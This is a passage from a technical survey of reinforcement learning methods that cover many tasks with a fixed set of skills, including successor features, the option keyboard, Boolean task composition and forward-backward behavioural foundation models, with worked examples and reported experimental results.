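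METRA is closer to mutual-information methods than it first appeared. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) showed that its map-learning step approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information, and that its reward for the policy leaves out a term that discourages exploration. They built a simpler method on the same principle, which did about as well as METRA on most of six simulated control tasks. When they put the missing term back, so that the policy maximised mutual information alone, the method failed to discover skills. They also say it is unclear how to extend such methods to environments with more objects, more randomness and a restricted view, which are common features of a big world.

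*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) rewards each skill for staying away from regions that other skills have explored, and adds a bonus for new states within the skill's own region. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) keeps METRA's objective for learning the map. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) uses symmetry, so that an ant-like robot's skills match when the scene turns by 90 degrees. Its skills covered more ground than METRA's, both for the ant and for a four-legged robot that sees camera images.

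Coverage in that comparison is the share of floor cells that the robot visits when the researchers draw 48 skills at random and run each for a fixed time. This is close to a policy cover, so it suits an agent that will go on to learn. But it ignores what the robot does in each cell and how long it stays. On the landing, the skills "go west" and "go east" together visit all three states, so they would have 100% coverage while still missing the best policy for the landing task.

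Other researchers no longer try to prepare the agent equally for every task. *COLLIE* (2026) describes a line of work called *guided skill discovery*, which uses prior knowledge to reduce unnecessary exploration. This should help if the designer correctly guesses which tasks will come up, but the agent will have practiced less for tasks nobody expected.

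## Combining learned policies when rewards are weighted sums

The skills in the previous section had to prepare an agent for any reward. A designer who knows in advance which quantities the rewards will depend on can do much better. If every task's reward is a weighted sum of the same few measurable quantities, a finite set of policies can provably provide the best behaviour for infinitely many tasks. This is the strongest result in favour of a fixed behaviour basis.

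### Evaluating an old policy on a new task

Suppose the robot's room has a charger and a wet patch. At each step the robot records two *reward features*: *c*, which is 1 if the step ended on the charger and 0 otherwise, and *m*, which does the same for the wet patch. The reward is

*w*₁*c* + *w*₂*m*

A task is then just a pair of weights. Weights of 1 and −1, for example, mean "get to the charger, but mind the wet patch". The return is

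(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*m*₁) + γ(*w*₁*c*₂ + *w*₂*m*₂) + …

= *w*₁(*c*₁ + γ*c*₂ + …) + *w*₂(*m*₁ + γ*m*₂ + …)

The two sums in the last line depend on the policy but not on the weights. Their expected values are the policy's *successor features*, the expected discounted totals of the reward features. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed them from an older method that predicts how often an agent will visit each state. Once the robot has a policy's successor features, it can find the policy's value on any task of this kind by multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results (an inner product).

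For example, say the robot has stored two routes to the charger. The direct one gets there on the sixth step, but its third and fourth steps end on the wet patch. The dry one gets there on the tenth step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

| Route | Charger total | Wet-patch total | Value with weights 1 and −1 | Value with weights 1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.90 | 1.54 | 4.37 | 2.83 |
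| Dry | 3.87 | 0 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

When the penalty for getting wet doubles, the robot can tell without trying either route again that the dry route is now better. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this zero-shot policy evaluation.

### Combining policies one action at a time

*Generalised policy improvement* uses these evaluations to make a new policy. In each state, the agent works out what it would collect if it took a given action and then followed a given stored policy forever. It does this for every action and every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest figure:

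the action *a* that maximises max over *i* of ψᵢ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

Here ψᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the list of successor features of policy *i* after action *a* in state *s*. The agent repeats the whole comparison in the next state.

Suppose one stored policy collects only red items and another only blue ones, and in the new task both colours are worth 1. The nearest red item is two steps west and the nearest blue one is three steps east. The red policy alone would earn 0.9 and the blue one 0.81, so the robot goes west. Once it has the red item, the blue policy has the higher value, so the robot turns round and collects the blue item. Its return is 0.9 + 0.9⁶, or about 1.43, which is more than either stored policy could earn alone.

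Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is never worse than any of the stored ones if the value estimates are exact, but it may still be worse than the best possible policy. Each estimate is for taking an action and then following one stored policy from then on, so the agent can undervalue an action that leads to high reward only if it switches policies later.

"Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning" tested a way of combining learned policies in a simulated world of four rooms, where the rewards for three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, the method earned more than twice as much reward as another method that also reused old policies. But the agent learned and stored a new policy for each task, so the experiment shows how stored policies help an agent that is still learning.

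In a second experiment, an agent practised moving a simulated two-joint arm to four targets and also did well on eight others. The designers had based the reward features on the distances to all 12 targets, so the features already covered the test tasks.

### How many tasks to store

Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the combined policy can fall short of the best one. The gap is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × *distance* + ε)

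The distance is the straight-line distance between the new task's weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. φ_max is the largest size the list of features can have at any step, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, features of size 1, a distance of 0.1 and exact estimates, the gap is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted total reward is 10. Value estimates that are off by 0.1 would add up to another 2 to the gap.

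With exact estimates, an agent that followed only the policy for the nearest stored task would satisfy the same bound. The bound therefore does not account for any benefit from combining policies, and the real gap may be much smaller.

One way to build a fixed set of skills is to store enough tasks that every possible task is close to a stored one. Barreto and colleagues describe this as a library of skills for a possibly infinite set of tasks. The table shows how large the library must be if each weight lies between 0 and 1 and every task must be within 0.1 of a stored one. The last column divides the volume of the task space by the volume that one stored task can serve, so no arrangement can use fewer stored tasks.

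| Features | Stored tasks on a regular grid | Fewest that any arrangement could need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2,027 |
| 8 | 2.6 billion | 25 million |

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that guarantees can extend to tasks whose rewards aren't exact weighted sums of the features. If the closest weighted sum differs from the reward by at most 0.05 at any step, the extra loss is at most 1, as it was for the rounded rewards in the first section. But for a task that the features leave out, such as keeping away from the window, the error can be as large as the reward itself, which makes the guarantee useless.

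### Convex coverage sets

Neighbouring tasks often have the same best policy, so the agent may need far fewer policies than the table suggests. The mining company in the first section needed only two to cover every pair of prices. Those two policies form a *convex coverage set*, which contains at least one optimal policy for every weighting of the features. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) proves that an agent with such a set that uses generalised policy improvement acts optimally on all of these tasks.

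Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds the set by checking only *corner weights*. With two features, these are the weights at which the best stored policy changes. Suppose the mining company has stored its two single-mineral policies and the two prices always add up to 1. The corner is where both prices are 0.5 and each policy earns 5. The mixed site, with 4 kilos of each mineral, would earn only 4 there, so the search ends. If the mixed site yielded 6 kilos of each, it would earn 6, and the company would add it to the set. That would create two new corners to check, where the prices are 0.6 and 0.4, in either order. By an older theorem, the agent's largest shortfall is always at a corner, so a finite number of checks can guarantee good behaviour on infinitely many tasks.

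In a small test problem, a submarine has to weigh the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. After SFOLS had learned three policies, generalised policy improvement could reproduce all the others in the coverage set.

Alegre and colleagues also compared frozen sets of policies with an agent that kept learning. The task used a simulated arm and four targets, whose weighting changed every 10,000 steps. The frozen set from SFOLS always matched or beat the alternatives, including a DQN agent that had to readapt after each change. This is good evidence that continual learning can be the worse choice, but all the tasks came from the space of weightings that the SFOLS set was built to cover.

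The theory also limits "every weighting" to weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Alegre and colleagues justify this by pointing out that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. Such rescaling can change what the weights add up to, but it can't make a negative weight positive. For tasks that penalise the wet patch, the designer therefore has to add a feature that is −1 there, and a robot that might be asked either to seek the patch or to avoid it needs both the positive and negative versions of the feature.

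The main difficulty is that the number of policies in a convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. With one feature for each cell of the robot's room, the set needs a policy for every vertex of the polytope in the previous section. Alegre and colleagues present SFOLS as a way to find the vertices, but like Yang and colleagues' procedure, it is impractical when there are around 4¹⁰⁰ of them.

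### Varying the weights from state to state

The *option keyboard* produces more behaviours from fewer policies by changing the weights while the agent acts. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) compares the stored policies to piano keys and combinations of them to chords. The task's reward stays the same, but a second policy, the *combining policy*, uses the current state to choose the weights for generalised policy improvement. It can, for example, make the robot avoid an object now and approach it later, which no single set of weights can do.

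In one experiment, an agent played a foraging game in which it had to keep its nutrients within healthy limits. At any moment, each nutrient could be desirable, undesirable or neutral. With *m* nutrients there are 3^*m* combinations, or 59,049 for ten nutrients, and without a way to combine skills the agent would need a separate option for each combination. The keyboard needs only ten options, plus an estimate of how much of each nutrient each option collects. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and the keyboard combined these skills to make it walk in directions between them.

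In both experiments, the combining policy had to learn by trial and error which combinations of options to use. The designers had also chosen the basic options by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) replaced those with options that the agent discovered itself. In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023) had the agent learn the reward features as well, in a 3D household environment, but they still trained the combining policy on the new tasks. None of this work proved that the basic options were sufficient.

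### Finding a basis for the keyboard

Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, give an algorithm that finds a sufficient basis for all tasks that are weighted sums of the features. It works as follows:

1. Learn the best policy for one task, such as the one that weights all features equally.
2. Train the combining policy on corner weights until the behaviours it produces give rise to no new corners.
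3. For each corner weight, test whether the combining policy can produce the best behaviour.
4. If it always can, stop. Otherwise, pick a task on which it fails, learn the best policy for that task, and add it to the basis.
5. Remove any stored policy that the basis doesn't need, and return to step 2.

The test in step 3 uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much the agent would gain by taking that action once and then going back to its usual behaviour:

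advantage = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state

Suppose the robot's expected return under the combining policy is 4 from its current cell. A step east brings no reward but leads to a cell where the expected return is 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its advantage is 0.5. If any choice of weights made the robot step east, a fully trained combining policy would already be using it. So no choice does, which means the stored policies can't express the action and the basis is incomplete.

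In practice the training is never quite complete, so a positive advantage may only mean that the combining policy needs more training. The experiments estimated advantages from a sample of past experience and added a policy for the task with the highest average positive advantage.

The main theorem is that the algorithm ends with a basis from which the keyboard can behave optimally on every task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. The basis never has more policies than the convex coverage set. It has the same number if policies for one task are useless for the others, for example if each task requires the agent to go down a separate corridor. The proof assumes that the agent learns each new base policy perfectly, and that training the combining policy always finds an optimal solution if there is one.

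The theorem covers only the number of base policies, but the combining policy also takes up memory. To complete step 2, the algorithm must train that policy on at least one task for each policy in the coverage set. If the coverage set is exponentially large, so is the number of tasks, and the combining policy must store how to behave on all of them. The algorithm therefore shifts much of the learning and storage from the base policies to the combining policy. Alegre and colleagues argue that the combining policy is easier to learn because it can often keep nearly the same weights for many time steps. They acknowledge that step 2 may take many rounds, and they stopped it after five in their experiments.

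### Tasks that are not weighted sums

The same basis also works for any other task where the best action in every state is also the best action for some weighted sum. The weighted sum can differ from state to state. "Collect all the red items before any blue ones" can be such a task. The robot first acts as if only red items mattered, then as if only blue ones did.

Alegre and colleagues prove with a small counterexample that the agent cannot solve some other tasks, however many policies it stores. The mining example shows why. Suppose the company can also leave its equipment idle, so that its four choices yield (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) or (0, 0) kilos of the two minerals. If either weight is positive, one of the single-mineral sites scores more than the mixed site. If neither weight is positive and at least one is negative, staying idle scores more. The keyboard can therefore never select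 the mixed site. An owner who prefers that site needs a new feature or a different way of choosing.

Even if a frozen keyboard's basis can express the best behaviour for a task whose reward isn't a weighted sum, the agent doesn't yet know how to produce that behaviour. It has to train the combining policy again for each such task.

### The experiments

Alegre and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, with 15 runs of each experiment. On weighted-sum tasks, they compared it with SFOLS and with a variant that picked its training tasks at random. All the methods received the same amount of experience per round, but the new method had to use half of its share for the combining policy, which left less for learning base policies.

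| Environment | What the agent does | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecart | Mines two ores and saves fuel | 3 | Near-optimal with two or three base policies |
| Highway | Drives fast, keeps right and avoids changing lanes | 3 | Better than SFOLS and the random variant |
| FetchPickAndPlace | Moves a block with a robot arm, with rewards based on its distance from several targets | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Lead over SFOLS grew with the number of features |
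| Item Collection | Collects all items of one type before any of the other | 2 | Solved after further training |

In FetchPickAndPlace, the lead over the random variant shrank as the number of features grew. Alegre and colleagues explain that more features make the keyboard more expressive, so the choice of base policies matters less.

Item Collection tested a task whose reward isn't a weighted sum. The new method and Alver and Precup's both solved it, the new one with less training, while a DQN agent that started from scratch failed. The comparison counted the experience used to train the combining policies but not the experience used earlier to learn the basis, which is a fair way to measure the benefit of having a basis.

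A recorded highway drive supports the claim that the combining policy's task is easy. For the first ten steps its weights hardly changed, while the base policy it had selected kept switching between steering, accelerating and doing nothing. The combining policy then selected another base policy to move into the right-hand lane, and later returned to the first to speed up.

The experiments on weighted sums used test tasks spread evenly over the possible weightings, so they measured coverage only within the chosen features. The number of base policies is also an imperfect measure of memory here, because all the policies shared one set of neural networks that took the task's weights as an input. Each time the agent learned a new policy, it practised the earlier tasks again to avoid forgetting them.

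### When the rules of the environment change

These guarantees assume that the rules of the environment stay the same, because a policy's successor features predict where its actions lead. If someone builds a partition across the robot's room, the stored totals become wrong in many cells, and correct weights can't fix them.

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the error bound to cover such changes. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, features and weights have size 1, estimates are exact, and the new task has the same weights as a stored one. If one step in 2,000 leads somewhere different than before, the bound on the gap is already 2, the same as for a task at a distance of 0.1. At one step in 400, the bound guarantees nothing because it reaches 10, which is the whole scale.

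That is a worst case, and their method did much better in practice. It stores predictions that depend on the rules as well as the reward, and it treats the rules of each environment as a weighted mixture of known ones. They trained it in a grid of 3 by 4 cells, with two chances of slipping sideways and two penalties per step, and tested it on 620 combinations of slip chance and penalty. On average it chose the best action in 93.6% of states. An earlier method that adapts only to the reward averaged 86.7% after training in the same four environments. In each test, the researchers told the agent the true slip chance and penalty. The method therefore relaxes one condition but requires another complete list, of the ways the world can change.

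### Combining skills with "and", "or" and "not"

Combining skills with logical operations is another way to cover more tasks with a fixed set. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) consider tasks in which an agent must reach one of several acceptable goals. An agent that has learned "go to a top room" and "go to a left room" should be able to carry out "go to a room that is at the top but not on the left" without further learning.

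Ordinary values don't allow this, because they only measure how well the agent can do by going to the nearest acceptable goal. If the nearest top room is on the right and the nearest left room is at the bottom, neither task's value shows how well the agent can do by going to the top-left room. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for every goal, with a heavy penalty for ending up at a different one. For each goal, the agent takes the larger of two tasks' values for "or" and the smaller for "and". For "not", it adds the values from a task in which every goal is acceptable and a task in which none is, then subtracts the value from the original task.

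The resulting behaviour is provably optimal. With *n* suitably chosen base tasks, an agent can tell 2^*n* goals apart and carry out a task for every set of them. Two base tasks give four goals and 16 tasks, and five give 32 goals and more than four billion tasks.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) makes this seem less surprising by proving that the agent never needs more than two base tasks, one in which every goal is acceptable and one in which none is. For any other task, the agent takes each goal's values from the first base task if the goal is acceptable in the new task, and from the second if it isn't. In the paper's experiments, learning more base tasks brought no improvement.

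In the robot's room, the two tables would each hold 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 numbers and cover about 10³⁰ tasks, one for each set of acceptable cells. But the robot solves all of these tasks the same way, by going to the nearest acceptable cell. It still needs only one policy per cell, as in the first section, and there are so many tasks because there are so many ways to choose a set of cells.

The proof requires all tasks to have the same states, actions and rules, and to differ only in their rewards at the goals. It also requires that actions have no random effects. For example, if two goals are side by side on a slippery floor and both are acceptable, a robot should take the shortest path because slipping does no harm, but if only one is acceptable, it may have to take a longer path. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which every set of acceptable goals can need its own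 policy, so the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of goals. However, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found in their own experiments that breaking the conditions did little harm, and that composed policies stayed optimal or very close to it even with random movements. The exponential case may therefore not be typical.

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extends the combination of skills to tasks with ordered steps, such as "go to a button and then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region". The agent translates the instruction into a small diagram of stages and, for each stage, combines its basic skills with "and", "or" and "not". To obey the ban on blue regions, the skills must also keep track of whether the agent has entered one.

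The agent can carry out any instruction whose progress it can track with a finite number of stages, again without further learning. This assumes that its actions have no random effects, that it can reach the goals it needs, and that someone has given it a complete list of the relevant facts, such as "at a button", and a way to detect each one. The theory guarantees a valid solution, but it may not be the quickest. To get optimal behaviour, the researchers let the agent continue learning, starting from the composed skills.

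## Models trained to act on any reward

The guarantees for successor features and the option keyboard depend on a list of reward features, which a designer usually has to choose. A *behavioural foundation model* learns its own list. Researchers train a network on reward-free experience of one environment, then freeze it. The frozen model is meant to be a zero-shot agent, which returns a good policy for any reward function. It aims to cover more tasks than any other frozen system discussed so far, and several research groups have measured how far such models fall short.

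### From a reward to a policy

Most of these results come from *forward-backward representations*, or FB, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. FB starts from a policy's discounted visits to each state, as in the landing example, but counts them separately for each starting cell *s* and first action *a*:

*M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *P*₁(*s*′) + γ*P*₂(*s*′) + γ²*P*₃(*s*′) + …

*P*ₜ(*s*′) is again the probability of being in *s*′ after *t* steps. If the reward depends only on where the robot ends up, these visits are all it needs to work out the action's value. In the room of 100 cells, a table of these visits has 40,000 entries, and every policy needs its own table.

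FB replaces the tables with two neural networks, *F* and *B*, which each output *d* numbers:

*M*_z(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*′) × ρ(*s*′)

The vector *z* is also a list of *d* numbers and specifies one policy from an infinite family. ρ(*s*′) is the share of the training data in which the robot was in *s*′. Roughly, *F* summarises where the robot is heading, and *B* summarises *s*′ as a destination.

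Multiplying both sides by the reward in *s*′ and adding up over all cells gives the value of the action on the left. On the right it gives *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*_r, where

*z*_r = the average of *r*(*s*′) × *B*(*s*′) over the training data

The reward therefore affects the calculation only through *z*_r. In each state, the policy for a vector *z* takes the action that maximises *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*. To act on a new reward, the agent computes *z*_r from a sample of states labelled with their rewards and follows the policy for it. To reach a particular state, the agent sets *z* to the value of *B* at that state, and to imitate a demonstration, it sets *z* to the average of *B* over the states in the demonstration.

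Training needs no rewards because the expected visits satisfy an equation. The expected visits to *s*′ from the current state equal the chance that the next step lands in *s*′, plus γ times the expected visits to *s*′ from the next state. The training program draws a vector *z* at random, picks a recorded step, and adjusts *F* and *B* to reduce the difference between the equation's two sides. Since *F* also defines the policies whose visits it predicts, the model has to learn the visits and the policies together.

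If the factorisation is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward function. But an exact factorisation can need as many dimensions as there are states, and in a continuous space it needs infinitely many. Touati and colleagues give a reason to expect that far fewer will often be enough. A physical system hardly moves in one short step, so predicting its next state requires distinguishing each state from its neighbours. Where the system ends up after a long run usually depends much less on where it started, so a summary with few dimensions loses less information.

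### What a short vector leaves out

A ring of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, gives an example of the loss. The robot can step either way or stay put. If *B* has only two components, the cosine and sine of the cell's angle around the ring, these are enough to find the best route to any single cell. Touati and colleagues point out that the same two features would suffice on a ring of any size, so a good choice of features can save a lot of memory.

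Suppose there may be a second charger in cell 4, directly opposite the one in cell 0. Cell 0 is at angle zero, so its features are (1, 0), and those of cell 4 are (−1, 0). The table shows what happens to a robot that starts in cell 4, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward in cell 0 | Reward in cell 4 | *z*_r | Policy | Return from cell 4 | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0.125, 0) | Go to cell 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
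| 1 | 0.9 | (0.0125, 0) | Go to cell 0 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | No preference | Anything from 0 to 10 | 10 |

Only the direction of the vector matters, so the first two tasks get the same policy. In the second task, this means the robot walks away from a charger that is nearly as good as the one it is heading for. In the third task, the two chargers cancel out and the vector contains no information.

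This failure occurs because the vector has too few features. Adding two more, the cosine and sine of twice the angle, would let it represent the pair of equal chargers, and eight features would represent every reward on the ring exactly. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), the FB-AWARE variant instead makes better use of the vector by letting the finer features depend on coarser information about the task. The features then no longer have to be the same for every task.

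### The first broad test

Touati and colleagues tested FB and ten versions of successor features in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. The 13 tasks included walking, running, flipping, jumping and reaching any of 20 goals in the maze. The models used 50 dimensions, or 100 in the maze, and learned from recordings of agents that had explored without a task. They then received either a goal or 10,000 states labelled with rewards, and had to act without further training.

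FB was compared with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, which was trained separately for each task on the same recordings with the rewards added. FB averaged 81% of TD3's score, and 85% with the recordings from one exploration method. The runner-up, at 74%, used successor features with smooth, wave-like functions similar to the sine and cosine on the ring.

Most of the other ways of learning features gave inconsistent results. In the maze, several of them probably learned little more than the agent's two coordinates. These give the agent's exact position, but a weighted sum of them can only reward going as far as possible in one direction, not stopping at a particular spot in the middle. Features that describe the state perfectly can therefore still be useless for describing tasks.

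TD3 used the same recordings, so the missing 19% is roughly the performance lost by preparing for every reward instead of one. It doesn't include anything both methods lost because the recordings were incomplete. The environments were also deterministic, so the score may not carry over to less predictable ones.

### Meta Motivo

FB alone did poorly with more complicated bodies. A humanoid that explores without guidance rarely collects useful experience, and little in the training directs a model of limited size towards the policies that people will want. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) therefore steered the training towards human movement. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid by setting 69 action values 30 times a second.

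The model was trained with 8,902 recorded human motions, about 29 hours in total. Averaging *B* over the states in a motion gives a vector whose policy should reproduce that motion. A discriminator learned to tell the recorded states from those the model visited with the same vector, and the policy earned a bonus when the two were hard to tell apart. The model also practised in the simulator throughout its training.

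After training, the model had to maximise 45 rewards, reach 50 poses and follow recorded motions, without having practised any of these as tasks. The table compares two sizes of the model with the best methods trained separately for each task.

| Measure | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 61% | 72% |
| Staying close to a target pose | 69% | 84% |
| Reaching a target pose | 48% | 67% |
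| Similarity to an unseen motion | 80% | 96% |
| Following an unseen motion throughout | 88% | 89% |

The smaller model averaged 73.4% across the three kinds of task. It followed 83% of the motions it had trained on and the same share of those it hadn't, so it had not simply memorised the training motions. It took about 12 seconds to find and carry out a policy for a new reward. A planner with access to the true simulator earned about 18% more reward but needed at least 30 minutes.

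The reward scores probably understate how well the model did. Fifty people compared clips of the model with clips of TD3, and judged that the two completed the reward tasks about equally often. They found the model's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3's in 4%. The recorded motions in effect supply a preference for natural movement, which a reward for moving forward quickly doesn't include.

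The larger model did better, which suggests that some of the shortfall was due to size, although the researchers also changed the network's design. Other failures came from the data. The model had trouble with movements on the ground, which were unlike most of the recorded motions, and it sometimes fell or stood up unnaturally. It received information only about its own body, so it couldn't find its way around or handle objects, and a larger network with the same inputs couldn't either.

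*OMG* (2026) describes the skills of Meta Motivo and a later model, BFM-Zero, as close to low-level execution. It puts a separate model in front of the robot's controller to turn language, audio or human motion into movements for the robot to follow. A set of skills that covered every way to move a body would still be far from covering everything a person might ask a robot to do.

### Better policies that the model didn't select

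A low score on a new task could mean that the model has no good policy for it, or that the model has a good policy but *z*_r selects a different one. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, separated these two explanations. They froze the policy network, which has millions of parameters, and let the agent practise the new task while changing only the vector *z*, which has at most a few hundred components.

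"Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models" tested four kinds of model, including FB and Meta Motivo, on 64 tasks. One of its methods, LoLA, tries several vectors close to the current one, runs each for 100 or 250 steps from the same starting state, and moves towards those that earn more reward. In 20 episodes, or practice runs, LoLA improved scores by about 10% in the simpler environments and about 40% on the humanoid by finding better policies that were already in the frozen set.

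Changing the whole policy network worked much worse. On the humanoid, performance collapsed within a few steps and didn't recover quickly. LoLA improved steadily, but it has to return the simulated body to states it was in before, which a real robot generally can't do. The other method, ReLA, needs no such resets. It trains a small network to estimate the value that the projected reward leaves out:

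value under the true reward = value under the projected reward + value under the difference

ReLA also ended with better policies, though in some environments its performance dropped before it improved.

Sikchi and colleagues investigated why the original choice of vector was poor by having a learner search for a vector using either the true reward or the model's reconstruction of it from its features. The true reward consistently led to better policies. Practising in the environment with the reconstructed reward could even make the policy worse, because the reconstruction was less accurate in states outside the training data. Much of the loss therefore came from the projection, as on the ring of eight cells.

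Incomplete training was evidently another cause. Two of the models improved by 10 to 15% when the learner used their own reconstructed rewards and their original training data, even though they should already have had the best policies for those rewards.

These results show that the frozen set of policies covers more tasks than the zero-shot scores suggest, but the agent needs some feedback to find the right policy. The improvements are measured from the model's own starting score, so they don't show that the best policy in the set is close to the best possible one.

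### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some goals can't be written as a sum of rewards. Suppose the owner of the mining company wants to maximise the product of the average yields of the two minerals. Tossing a coin each day to choose between the two single-mineral sites gives an average of 5 kilos of each, and a product of 25. The mixed site gives 4 × 4 = 16, and always going to the same single-mineral site gives 0. Yet at any pair of prices, the coin toss earns no more on average than always going to whichever single-mineral site earns more.

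FB's policies need not include any that act at random, since every ordinary reward has an optimal policy that doesn't. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for randomness during training. In this version, Soft FB, the direction of *z* still represents a reward, and its length controls how random the policy is, from completely random at 0 to almost deterministic close to 1.

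They prove that an exact model has a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any objective that is a differentiable function of the visits. No general formula turns such an objective into a vector, so in the toy experiments the agent drew 1,024 vectors, predicted the visits each would lead to, and chose the vector whose predicted visits best met the objective. This takes extra computation but no practice on the task.

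In the toy environment, the agent picks a point on a plane and stays there. When the objective was to spread its visits as widely as possible, FB scored 0.37 and Soft FB 0.90, both with a separate network to predict the visits. On a task with a constraint, FB scored 0 and Soft FB 0.65, but Soft FB's score varied greatly between its three runs. Both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. In the same kinds of environment that Touati and colleagues had used, Soft FB explored more widely than FB and imitated an expert's states and actions much more closely. It still matched FB on ordinary rewards when its policies had little randomness.

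More data or a larger network would not reliably have given FB these policies, because its training never required them, just as the landing robot's training never required waiting. Vector length does limit the new guarantee, however. Bagatella and colleagues say that retrieving every random policy would take infinitely long vectors, so a practical model finds only some of them.

### Missing data and unreliable observations

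FB's performance depends on its training data. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* varied only that data, training FB on three sets of recordings and testing it on 17 tasks in four environments. The average score was 389 with recordings from an algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states, 269 with recordings of DIAYN's skills, and 111 with recordings of random actions. Cutting each set to 100,000 steps lowered the average over all three from 256 to 99.

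FB fails on small datasets because it overestimates the value of actions that the data don't contain. During training, it repeatedly selects the action it predicts is best in the next state. If it overestimates an action that nobody tried, nothing in the recordings corrects the error. As the datasets shrank, the predicted values rose while the actual returns stayed low. One test in the thesis used maze recordings with every leftward move removed. The remaining data were enough to reach two goals, but FB reached neither.

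A modified version of FB that lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions improved scores on both small datasets and recordings of controllers that had pursued a single task. On the small datasets, it raised the average score from 99 to 148, closing about a third of the gap to the score with full data. On the single-task recordings, FB scored only a tenth as much as a standard method trained for that task. The modified version did 6.8 times better than FB but fell short of the standard method.

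Even a large set of recordings is not always enough. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a version of FB only on recordings, using all 30 million steps that their own model had collected during training. It did substantially worse than their own model, which could try out its policies and learn from the results.

Unreliable observations cause a different kind of failure. The thesis tested FB in three environments, either adding noise to the agent's observations or blanking out a fifth of them. In five of the six cases, FB scored less than half of what it scored with perfect observations. Unreliable observations can cause errors in *F* about where the agent is and, if the labelled examples are unreliable too, errors in *B* about what the task is.

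The remedy was a memory of the last 32 observations and actions. It raised the scores in most cases, and on the four-legged robot it brought them close to the scores with perfect observations. The agent's weights stayed frozen, so the improvement came from a better way of working out its current situation rather than from new skills.

### When the environment changes

FB has no input for the rules of the environment, so a model trained in several environments averages over them. Suppose the robot starts halfway along a corridor, and the door is at the north end in half of the training layouts and at the south end in the rest. If the robot can't see which layout it is in, *F* predicts the average number of visits to the charger behind the door. Going north and going south then look equally good, and either choice is wrong in half of the training layouts.

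Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found this problem in practice and proposed a remedy in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*. A separate network converts one short, reward-free run of random exploration into a vector that summarises the current environment's rules, and *F* receives that vector as well as *z*. Their best version, Rotation-FB, also draws the training vectors *z* from a different region for each set of rules, so that policies for different environments interfere less.

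They compared it with FB and with a version that received a label for each training environment. Higher scores are better, and the ant's scores use a different scale.

| Environment | What changes | FB, seen / unseen | With labels, seen / unseen | Rotation-FB, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | Walls and doors | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Point-mass maze | Layout | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.55 |
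| Walking ant | Wind direction | 390 / 250 | 780 / 50 | 640 |
| Object scene | Friction | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.55 |

The labelled version had enough capacity to do well in every environment it had seen, so model size was not the main reason for FB's low scores there. In new environments, where a label doesn't help, the labelled version did even worse than FB. Rotation-FB did better because it could observe how its environment behaved. It infers the new rules, which had to be supplied to the robust successor features in the previous section. It needs enough observations to do this, and it performed poorly when the exploratory run was shorter than a full episode.

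Plain FB can sometimes handle a change in the rules. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* trained it on simulated bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. At the usual values in between, it matched a model trained on those values in two of three environments. At double the usual values, it fell short in all three. Averaging a light body and a heavy one probably gives a fair guide to a medium one, but averaging two door positions may lead the agent into a wall.

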